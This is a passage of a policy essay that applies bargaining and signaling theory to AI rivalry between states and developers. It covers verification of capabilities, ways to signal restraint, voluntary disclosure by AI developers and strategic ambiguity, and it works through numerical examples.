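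If B knows no more than the test shows, both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and both would accept a settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If B knows its true strength, A will demand 0.7 after a result that indicates B is weak, and a strong B will refuse. Conflict then occurs a quarter of the time, so even this poor test halves the rate that would occur without it.

### What the next training run will bring

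Even perfect tests of today's models would leave developers uncertain about the next model's capabilities. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, as recently as early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, while Fable 5 scored 88 percent. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 percent on a software engineering test and Fable 5 scored 65.5 percent, the largest jump between consecutive frontier releases that Mercor had recorded on the test.

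Fable 5 beat the previous best model by less than one point on Epoch AI's overall index. A government that watched only the index would have missed how far Anthropic had advanced in particular skills, some of which could matter more to a rival than the overall score.

The overall trend can also change. Epoch AI's index rose by only 6 points a year for models without built-in step-by-step reasoning. A September 2024 forecast that assumed this pace would continue would have been about 14 points too low by June 2026, a full year of progress at the new pace. The speed of these gains fits Brundage's forecast better than Kreps's, but it also shows why two developers could honestly disagree about what their next training runs would produce.

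### Whether the uncertain period is the most dangerous

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Rivals cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so they may assume the worst and feel pressure to strike before they fall behind. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that developing AGI quickly could be safer than prolonging the uncertainty, if governments and leading companies can observe one another's progress.

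Her argument combines uncertainty about a rival with uncertainty about the technology. The numerical examples suggest that uncertainty about a rival is more dangerous, since two sides that know equally little can still find a deal. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* even treats shared uncertainty as a reason to cooperate, because no side can be confident of winning. It warns that a side that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures.

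By Powell's condition, faster development also makes it more likely that power will shift by more than the bargaining surplus before the sides can adjust their terms. Kreps's argument does not remove this risk, so her case for transparency is stronger than her case for acceleration. She suggests tracking computation, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, which could reduce uncertainty about a rival without speeding up development.

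Karl Mueller, in the same collection, is more concerned with what leaders believe. He focuses on preventive attacks, in which a state tries to stop a rival's real or imagined progress, because he sees them as the path to conflict most closely linked to governments' decisions about AI. Leaders launch such an attack only if they fear what the rival might achieve and think attacking is worth the risk. Better measurements may not change either judgment, because a government could know a rival's exact test scores and still misjudge what the model would do for the rival's army or economy.

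A country that is behind in developing AGI does not always have a reason to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military power AGI would bring. But he notes that companies and individuals who benefit from promising investors dramatic results have more influence on how that power is perceived than the US government does.

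### Reaching a deal without knowing who is ahead

An intermediary could test both rivals' models in the same way and give both sides the results at the same time. In the example where A's chance is either 0.3 or 0.9, this would prevent A from learning the answer alone. A deal would remain possible either way, with A's share between 0.2 and 0.4 if its chance is 0.3, and at least 0.8 if its chance is 0.9. The two sides would find it easier to agree on the testing rules before the tests start, because neither can know the results yet.

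Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for such tests. At the lowest, testers can only question the model, while at the highest they can examine its internal workings and retrain it. The highest level would probably give the most accurate results, but it would also expose more secrets. If a low score helped one side, that side would still have reason to hide its best model or the tools that bring out the model's full abilities.

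The rivals could also make the terms depend on a later test. Suppose each still believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the test can show which side would win. They agree that this side will get 0.95 of the prize and the other 0.05. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, which is more than the 0.6 it expects from conflict, so both can sign without giving up their optimism. Both will also keep the agreement after the test, because fighting would bring the predicted winner only 0.9 and the predicted loser less than nothing.

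The test itself is the weak point, because current benchmarks do not show who would win an AI race, let alone a war. A side might also train its model on the test questions if it would gain from a high score, or hide its model's abilities if a high score would bring stricter limits. The losing side is more likely to reject the result if the test is a poor predictor of the real contest.

The reference agreement avoids much of this difficulty because it limits computation, which an intermediary can measure without knowing what a model can do. The two sides may also accept a cap more easily if neither can predict which of them it will favor. But a fixed cap will allow more capable models as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years the cap would permit a model that would have required eight times the cap at signing.

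The parties could lower the cap after each round of joint tests, but a side that had privately learned how much it stood to lose would resist. Instead, they could set a schedule of reductions at the start. The schedule might turn out to be too strict or too loose, but they could agree on it before either knew whom it would favor.

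## Resolve and intentions, which inspectors cannot read

An inspector can count a government's chips and test its models, at least roughly, because both already exist. The government's resolve and its plans for a decisive strategic advantage concern choices its leaders have not yet faced. Even if an intermediary could read cabinet papers and interview ministers, officials who expected this could write the papers with the intermediary in mind, and the ministers may not know how they would act in a crisis.

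A government's conduct is also poor evidence of its intentions, because the same action can serve several motives. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives the example of China's push for control of the South China Sea. China may want the area's natural resources or see the area as part of its national identity, and neither motive matters much to the United States. It may instead want to shift the regional military balance or control shipping, which would matter a great deal.

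Even a perfect reading of intentions could soon be out of date, because new leaders take office and current leaders may want more once domination becomes possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the type shift problem. No official has ever held the kind of power a decisive advantage would bring, so past behavior is a weak guide to how anyone would use it.

A state bargaining over a prize wants to exaggerate its resolve to its rival, while a state that fears a preventive attack wants its intentions to seem more harmless than they are.

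### Paying now or paying for backing down

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their claims believable. They can sink costs by paying at once for something like a troop mobilization, whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through. For example, a president who makes a public threat ties their hands if voters would punish a retreat.

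In the earlier example of a weak or strong B, sinking costs could not work because a strong B had no reason to incur them. Suppose B instead publicly stakes 0.3, which it loses only if it concedes more than 0.4 to A. A strong B would never concede that much, so it would never lose the stake. A weak B can make the same stake, but conceding 0.7 would then leave it with nothing, so it would rather fight and expect 0.3. Both types will now refuse any demand above 0.4.

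If A thinks the two types are equally likely, it expects an average of 0.35 from conflict, so it demands 0.4 and B accepts. The stake prevents conflict by changing what a weak B would do, even though A still does not know which type of B it faces.

Tying hands can also backfire. If A is more than two-thirds sure that B is weak, it expects more than 0.4 from conflict and will fight a B that can no longer back down. Without the stake, A would have demanded 0.7, and only a strong B would have fought. In Fearon's model, too, tying hands creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs, although leaders who tie their hands do better on average. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal, but Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning that prevents bluffing there does not always hold in practice.

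*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of signal, installment costs and reducible costs. A state pays installment costs in the future whatever it does, such as the cost of maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory. It pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by doing what it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense through lower losses if it goes to war. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a claim more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

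### Why it is harder to look harmless than determined

Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it of one's resolve. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but a hawkish public may not mind if the leader breaks a promise to an adversary. Experiments have found that the public punishes leaders less for breaking such promises than for abandoning threats, or does not punish them at all.

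Reassuring a rival can also endanger a state that means no harm, because cutting its forces makes it more vulnerable to other states. If harmless states are unwilling to risk sending strong signals, dangerous states can appear harmless by copying their weak ones.

A rising state with hostile aims has a further reason to behave well, because it will be better able to act on those aims later. In the early 2000s, some American observers pointed out that they would expect the same cooperation from a hostile China that needed time to grow. In an AI race, the leader may be the rising state, and its rivals have the same reason to distrust its good behavior.

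Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. A wary state could impose limited containment on every rising rival, even those that seemed cooperative, so that a hostile one would gain less by pretending to be friendly. Or it could withdraw from a region and see how the rival used its new freedom.

### A game about restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* uses a game between two states to test whether a leader could reassure a rival. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. It is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. An aggressive A would gain from violating B's sovereignty, while a restrained A would not. The game has three steps:

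1. A chooses whether to send a signal of restraint, and how large a cost to attach to it.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If B waits, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back. If A exploits it, B loses V_B, which is more than c, and an aggressive A gains V_D. If A holds back, both sides get 0, apart from any cost of the signal.

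Suppose each side would lose 1 in an attack, an aggressive A would gain 3 from exploiting B, and B would lose 5 if exploited. B thinks A is as likely to be aggressive as not. Without a signal, B expects to lose 2.5 by waiting and 1 by attacking, so it attacks.

Suppose A can pay a sunk cost to look harmless. A restrained A would pay up to 1, because an attack would cost it 1. An aggressive A would pay up to 4, because avoiding the attack saves it 1 and lets it gain 3 later. An aggressive A would therefore pay any amount that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from the payment and attacks anyway. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A pays them whether or not it later exploits B.

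Tying hands works better. Suppose A commits to losing a stake of 3 if it exploits B. A restrained A loses nothing by making this commitment. An aggressive A can make it too, but would then gain nothing from exploiting B, so B can safely wait without knowing which type A is. A stake of 2 would be too small, because an aggressive A would still gain 1 by exploiting B.

A reducible cost can work the same way. A deposits 3 at the start and recovers the deposit only if it holds back. This works even if A does not care about its reputation, because the penalty is a material loss.

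None of these signals reveals A's type in the basic game. An aggressive A always prefers to copy a restrained one, since even holding back is better for it than being attacked. This changes if an aggressive A is afraid to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up. Suppose the stake is 5 and this fear means that an aggressive A would lose 1.5 by holding back. It would lose 2 by exploiting B, but only 1 by refusing the stake and being attacked, so it would refuse. B could then tell the two types apart, but half the time it would learn that A was aggressive and go to war.

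| Signal | When A pays | Does it hold back an aggressive A in the basic game? | Can it reveal A's type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever A does later | No | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever A does | No | No |
| Tied hands | Later, only if A exploits B | Yes, if the stake is at least V_D | Only if an aggressive A would rather fight than leave its advantage unused |
| Reducible cost | At once, but A recovers it by holding back | Yes, if the deposit is at least V_D | Only under the same condition |

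The hard part is finding a large enough stake. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. A dominant state might not care much about damage to its reputation either.

B also has to consider that a restrained A might become aggressive after the signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* calculates that B should wait only if the chance of such a change is at most c/V_B, which is 20 percent in the example. But this assumes that an aggressive A would exploit B despite the stake. In the basic game, a stake of 3 would deter an aggressive A too, so the change is dangerous only if A's new leaders would gain more than 3 from domination.

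The same threshold shows why uncertainty can help. Suppose B sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that A will get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that A will then abuse it. The chance of all three is 12.5 percent, which is below the threshold, so B would wait even without a signal.

A could also give B more reason to wait. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller suggests offering rivals benefits, such as shared technology, that make peace more attractive than attack. If waiting brought B a benefit worth 1 before A gained its advantage, B would tolerate a 40 percent chance of exploitation instead of 20 percent, even if it trusted A no more than before.

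### Limiting what a dominant state could do

B would not need to know A's intentions if A were unable to act on bad ones. A could build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments, or that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such measures foreclosure guarantees.

These are claims about machines, so inspectors could in principle check them. They would have to confirm that the known systems have the promised limits and that there are no secret systems without them. Passing one test would not be enough, because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. Even an AI with no obviously dangerous abilities could speed up research that others then use to make weapons.

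A less ambitious approach would use model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The United States could get developers to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in these documents. Rivals could read them and, with access to the models, test whether the models follow them. But training does not always make a model follow its specification, and a later government could have the specification changed. Programs that can inspect each other's code might go further by making one side's restraint conditional on the other's.

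Some of the proposed limits apply to weapons instead of AI models. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large share of the owner's arsenal and if nobody could fool their attack detection. Each side would also have reason to propose triggers that it secretly knew how to fake. The two sides may find it easier to agree on a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace, because the missile only has to detect its own location.

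Military AI is especially hard to limit because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognizable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. An inspector could then see how much of a country's AI was military, but not what its leaders planned to do with it.

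A could also give someone else partial control over something it values. The United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country over which it had little influence and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a deposit with a fixed return date would restrain A only until that date. A dominant state might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

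The penalty could also be automatic. A switch might cut power to a state's important military data centers if sensors detected that the state had launched a first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant's complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But with an automatic switch, a false alarm or faked evidence could disable the defenses of a state that had kept its promise.

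*Demonstrating Restraint* considers it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today. Giving Congress more say over the use of force would be less drastic and would make a broken promise more politically damaging at home. But the law would have to be worded to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long.

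### What governments and companies have signaled

In October 2023, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The paper classed public pledges to test models as tying hands, and licensing rules and investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It classed accounting for the chips in data centers as an installment cost, and investing in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. By the logic of the restraint game, a government's willingness to pay for chip accounting would not show what it would do once dominant, though the accounting would still provide useful information about the chips.

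CSET also warned that companies lead much of AI development and may have interests that conflict with their home governments'. Rivals may not distinguish these companies from their governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as part of American state power. A reckless American company could therefore undermine the US government's reassurances.

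After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would have a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CSET had pointed to the benefits of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a side that receives a message over a hotline still has to decide whether to believe it.

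At the September summit, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's call reveals little about China's aims, because a country behind in AI has reason to want limits on the country ahead whether or not its own aims are hostile.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans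 in charge of military AI*.

Both presidents gave up little to make the pledge, and neither has announced a penalty for breaking it, so by Fearon's standards it is a weak signal. Repeated talks could still be useful, because they give each side regular chances to notice changes in the other's aims. They might also reveal that a rival is considering a preventive attack while there is still time to offer it something more convincing than the pledge.

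Anthropic has gone further than a pledge by giving outside evaluators ongoing access. This access is an installment cost because it continues to take up staff time and reduce the company's secrecy. It also ties Anthropic's hands to the extent that the evaluators can expose a broken commitment. The executives who endorsed a slower pace in September staked mainly their reputations, which may matter much less to them than winning the race. Two companies in the same country could put more at stake by signing a contract with a large penalty for breaking its limits, if the law allowed it.

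## Whether developers would prove their claims voluntarily

A government cannot show inspectors its future choices, but an AI developer can let outsiders test its models and count its chips, and it might do so voluntarily. Economists studying sellers with hidden information found that, under certain conditions, nearly every seller that can prove its quality will do so, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. This process is called unraveling.

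### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose five developers have models of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing. Observers know there is one developer at each level, but not which is which. Every developer wants observers to rate it as highly as possible.

If no developer proves its quality, observers rate each one 3, the average. Developers 4 and 5 can raise their ratings by proving their quality. The average of the silent developers then falls to 2, so developer 3 gains by proving its quality too. That leaves developers 1 and 2 with an average of 1.5, so developer 2 also gains by proving its quality.

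| Still silent | Observers' rating of a silent developer | Who gains by proving its quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Observers who can follow this reasoning to its end rate any silent developer 1 from the start.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the result with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. If the seller says it holds at least six, they conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman's seller is a monopolist that will never deal with these buyers again, which gives it the strongest reason to mislead them. An AI developer with no close competitor would face the same pressure.

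*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", presuming that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters to them. If buyers can take in only a few facts, he can report the best ones, and buyers presume that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. A reader could apply the same rule to the benchmarks missing from a company's announcement of a new AI model.

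The full result depends on five assumptions:

- Developers can prove their quality and cannot fake the proof.
- Proof is free.
- Observers know that a silent developer could have proved its quality.
- Observers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Every developer wants every observer to rate it higher on the same scale.

Product demonstrations and laws against false advertising keep the salesman in Milgrom's example honest. Rival states have no court that would punish a false claim about AI, so a trusted intermediary would have to keep them honest. The claim must also be specific enough to check. In Grossman's example, a patient cannot easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe, with no further detail, is also hard to verify.

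### What keeps developers silent

Suppose proof costs 1.2. Developer 5 proves its quality, because it keeps 3.8 instead of the average rating of 3. The other four then have an average of 2.5, so developer 4 also proves its quality and keeps 2.8. The last three have an average of 2, and developer 3 would keep only 1.8 after paying, so it stays silent, as do developers 1 and 2.

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure to the theory. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general rule that a firm discloses only if its quality is above a threshold T, where T minus the cost equals the average quality of the firms below T. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, T is twice the cost, so the bottom fifth of firms stay silent at a cost of 0.1 and all of them stay silent at a cost of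 0.5.

The outcome can also depend on what observers expect. Suppose proof costs 1.2 and observers expect developer 3 to prove its quality, so they rate a silent developer only 1.5. Developer 3 will then pay for proof, because that leaves it with 1.8 instead of 1.5. Developers 1, 2 and 3 all end up with less than the 2 they would each have had if observers had expected developer 3 to stay silent, and developers 4 and 5 gain nothing. Smith proves that whenever two such outcomes are possible, every firm does at least as well in the one with less disclosure.

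Proving a claim takes an AI developer staff time, can delay releases and creates a risk that testers will leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The most advanced developer may have the most valuable secrets and therefore the most to lose by proving its claims. If so, some of the developers that offer no proof would be among the best.

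Even a tiny cost can stop a party from proving favorable information if it gains nothing by doing so, like the strong B in the earlier bargaining example. But A would gain 0.2 if it learned that B was strong and so avoided fighting it, so A could cover any cost of proof below 0.2 and still gain.

A developer may also be silent because it has no evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Economists took from this work the explanation that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

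Suppose each of the five developers has a 50 percent chance of being unable to prove its quality. Observers then rate a silent developer at about 2.57, and developers 1 and 2 stay silent even when they have proof. If the chance is only 10 percent, the rating falls to 1.71 and only developer 1 has a reason to stay silent. Developers that cannot prove their quality average 3 in both cases, so observers underrate them more when such developers are rarer.

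Even a small chance that a firm has no proof can let many firms with proof stay silent. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a firm has no proof with probability p, Smith's equation puts the quality threshold for staying silent at √p / (1 + √p). When p is 1 percent, the bottom 9 percent of firms with proof can stay silent. When p is 25 percent, the bottom third can.

A developer's claim that it lacks the information is believable when it has not finished testing a model, but much less so for the amount of computation used in training, which it should know. When a developer clearly has the information, Smith thinks the cost of disclosure is a more likely reason for its silence.

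Developers can also stay silent because observers are too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then chose an action. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Those who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

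Suppose 60 percent of observers always rate a silent developer 3 and the rest reason correctly. If developers 1 and 2 stay silent, their average rating is 2.4, which is higher than the rating developer 2 would get by proving its quality. If only 30 percent of observers rate silent developers this way, developer 2 does better by proving its quality.

Governments have analysts whose job is to be suspicious, so they may be harder to fool than the receivers in an experiment. But they will negotiate few AI agreements and may not learn for years what a silent rival was hiding, so they will get little of the feedback that helped those receivers. They could also treat a rival's silence as proof of a secret program when the rival has none.

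### Looking strong to rivals and harmless to regulators

Grossman's seller always wants buyers to think the box holds more apples, but an AI developer may want investors and rivals to think its model is powerful while hoping that regulators and potential attackers think it is not. A test showing that the model can find flaws in military software would impress investors and rivals, but it would also alarm regulators and potential attackers.

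Suppose proof is again free, but a hostile state will attack any developer it knows has quality 5, and that developer would lose everything. Developer 5 now stays silent, which raises the average rating of the silent developers and gives developer 2 a reason to stay silent too. Only developers 3 and 4 prove their quality. Observers rate all the silent developers 2.67, including developer 5, the strongest. Similarly, in a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, which Smith describes, a firm may disclose only moderate results when good news makes another party more likely to take a harmful action.

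Silence protects developer 5 only as long as the attacker is unwilling to strike on a one-in-three chance of being right. Some states may still prefer to keep their rivals uncertain.

A developer's good news can also help its competitors. Smith distinguishes news about one firm's own advantage, such as a cheaper way of making its product, from news about an opportunity open to everyone, such as strong demand. A firm has good reason to publish the first kind if it discourages competitors, but the second kind may attract them. Proof that a new training method works might persuade a lagging developer that it cannot catch up, or it might show that developer which method to copy.

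A party may refuse to prove a true claim if the proof would also reveal a secret, even when proof is free and everyone knows it is possible. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a strong country that keeps out inspectors who could confirm its strength because they would also discover its weak point.

### Proving an ability and proving its absence

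A developer can prove that its model has an ability by having the model demonstrate it once in front of witnesses. If the model solves a hard new problem, the witnesses don't need to know how it did so to conclude that it is at least that capable. A developer that wants to look strong will demonstrate as much as it can, so unraveling can proceed.

When developers want to look harmless, they have to disclose in the opposite order. The safest developer would prove its claim first, then the next safest, until observers took silence as a sign of danger. But each would have to prove an upper limit on its model's capabilities, by showing that the model cannot do something. If even the safest developer cannot prove this, observers cannot treat its silence as evidence that it is dangerous.

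Clean test results are still evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, especially when there are several. Suppose observers think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has the ability, and that each test would detect it half the time if it existed. Three clean results lower the chance to about 11 percent, and five lower it to about 3 percent. This assumes that the tests fail independently. If they all miss the ability for the same reason, five clean results may be little better than one.

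Evaluators can run more varied tests when they have more time and access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators with up to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators who can retrain a model on their own data also get a more reliable upper limit on its abilities, because retraining can bring out behavior that ordinary questions miss. A developer that wants to prove a model harmless therefore has to reveal more secrets than one that wants to prove it powerful.

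The developer may also have run its own tests on the model and kept the worst results private. Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". OpenAI has offered a partial substitute. Charnock and colleagues note that it attested to METR, an outside evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR learned something without seeing those results, but unless someone checks the files, relying on such a statement means trusting the company.

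Grossman suggests that when a quality is too costly to verify, the seller can instead guarantee against an event that everyone can see, such as a car breaking down. Buyers who value insurance prefer a full guarantee, so they take anything less as a sign of poor quality. A developer could similarly accept a large penalty if its model caused a specified kind of accident. But Grossman's argument requires the chance of a breakdown to depend only on the product's quality, whereas a model's accidents also depend on who uses it and how. The penalty would also be unenforceable after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, and no company could pay for that much damage.

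Under the reference agreement, each side has to show that it has no undeclared training runs above the limit. This is easier to prove than a claim about what a model cannot do, because a country could account for each of its advanced chips if the intermediary had a complete list of them. The country would still have to show that the list was complete.

### What AI developers disclose

If unraveling worked well in the AI industry, most companies would disclose nearly everything that outsiders cared about and could check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers on how much they reveal about their flagship models, suggests that they do not. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computation they used for training, and how people used their models after release. The reference agreement would require them to declare their training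 computation.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the drop in the average may come from changes to the index. Researchers made several criteria stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). All nine companies assessed in both years prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did so in 2025. The index team wrote the reports for the other two, Anthropic and Mistral.

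Companies' scores also differed widely. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide incentives. If customers and investors punished silence as severely as Milgrom's buyers do, the companies in the lowest group would have a strong reason to disclose more.

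The scores do not show which of the five assumptions fails. Developers know roughly how much computation they used, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why they do not disclose it. They may fear helping competitors or have found that few customers care. A company with a low score might still tell an intermediary what it will not publish.

Charnock and colleagues point out that developers often invite outside assessments that no law requires, and argue that the benefits of giving evaluators more access might outweigh the drawbacks. But evaluators often get limited access, and some developers report only results obtained with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. This roughly fits the theory, which predicts that when proof is burdensome and observers are not very skeptical, companies will offer the less burdensome kinds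 and withhold the rest. Anthropic has gone further by deciding to give evaluators ongoing access.

The simple theory also fails to predict how often firms volunteer bad news. Smith notes that managers do this frequently, perhaps to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits for hiding problems. An AI developer that expects a dangerous incident to become public anyway has similar reasons to report it first.

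### What a cheap intermediary would do to silence

A trusted intermediary could make it safer for developers to prove their claims by making leaks less likely. It could also reduce doubt about whether a silent developer was able to prove anything. Charnock and colleagues describe technical tools that could help, such as secure enclaves, which let evaluators work on a model without exposing sensitive information. They think these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

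If an intermediary lowers the cost of proof in the example from 1.2 to 0.4, developers 2 and 3 join developers 4 and 5 in proving their quality. Only developer 1 then stays silent, so silence identifies it.

| Developer | Result when proof costs 1.2 | Result when proof costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (silent) | 1 (silent) |
| 2 | 2 (silent) | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 (silent) | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

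Developer 2 uses the new service but would be better off if the service didn't exist. It used to get a rating of 2 for free, and now it pays 0.4 to avoid a rating of 1. Cheaper proof can also raise the total amount developers spend. At a cost of 1.2 each, two developers pay 2.4 in total, while at 0.9 each, three pay 2.7.

It is debatable whether this pressure amounts to coercion. Nobody has threatened developer 1, and it loses only a better reputation than it deserved. But observers may also treat a developer as the worst of the five when it is staying silent to protect a legitimate secret. A powerful state that announces it will sanction or attack anyone who refuses inspection is making a threat, even if inspection is formally voluntary.

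Smith lists a defendant's refusal to testify as one situation the theory loosely describes. American courts can tell a jury not to hold that refusal against the defendant, but nobody can instruct a rival government to do the same. An agreement could forbid its parties from openly punishing a refusal, but they would still draw conclusions from it.

Whether the pressure to prove claims is worthwhile depends on what people do with the information. In the five-developer example, proof only changes who gets which rating. A developer that did not yet know its own quality would expect 3 if proof were impossible and 2.68 if it cost 0.4, so it would prefer that the service did not exist. Jovanovic similarly concludes that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, and he recommends subsidizing sales made without disclosure. He cautions that this may depend on special features of his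 model, such as the impossibility of lying.

When two rivals are bargaining, proof can also prevent a conflict. In the example with a weak or strong B, A thinks the two types are equally likely. Half the time, a check would prevent a conflict that wastes 0.2, so it would save 0.1 on average. The two sides together would gain if the check cost less than 0.1.

If a developer has an innocent reason for staying silent, an intermediary could help by confirming it. In the example where one developer in ten cannot prove its quality, observers would rate such a developer 3 instead of 1.71 if the intermediary confirmed that the developer had no proof. But the intermediary would have to establish that no test results existed, which is another claim of absence. A developer that expected bad results could also get this confirmation by never running the tests, so it would be better for the intermediary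 to offer to run them.

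## When staying ambiguous pays more than proof

Some parties refuse to prove anything even when proof is easy and reliable. A country without weapons may want its enemies to wonder whether it has some, and one with weapons may not want to admit it. If both refuse inspection, a refusal no longer shows that a country is weak, so unraveling does not begin.

### How doubt can deter an attack

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a strong state A and a weaker state B. B starts without advanced weapons and can pay to develop them, though the attempt may fail. A cannot see whether B has tried or succeeded. B then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost little. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

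Each side also has a secret that no inspector can check. Only A knows how much it would gain from an attack. B is probably an ordinary state, but it may be what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning it might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists.

The following numbers fit the model's assumptions. A's gain from attacking, a, is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, and B has a 10 percent chance of being crazy. Trying to develop weapons lowers B's payoff by 2.88 and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

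| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets a − 6, B gets −1 | A gets a, B gets −10 |
| A holds back | A gets −1, or −11 if B is crazy; an ordinary B gets 0 | Both get 0 |

If a is below 0, A is a dove and would not attack even an unarmed B. If a is above 4, A is a hawk and would attack even an armed B. If a is between 0 and 4, A is an opportunist, which attacks if it knows B is unarmed but not if it knows B is armed.

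If inspections always reveal whether B is armed, B will always try to arm. An unarmed B faces a 50 percent chance of attack, because everyone except the doves would attack it, while only the hawks, who make up 10 percent, would attack an armed B.

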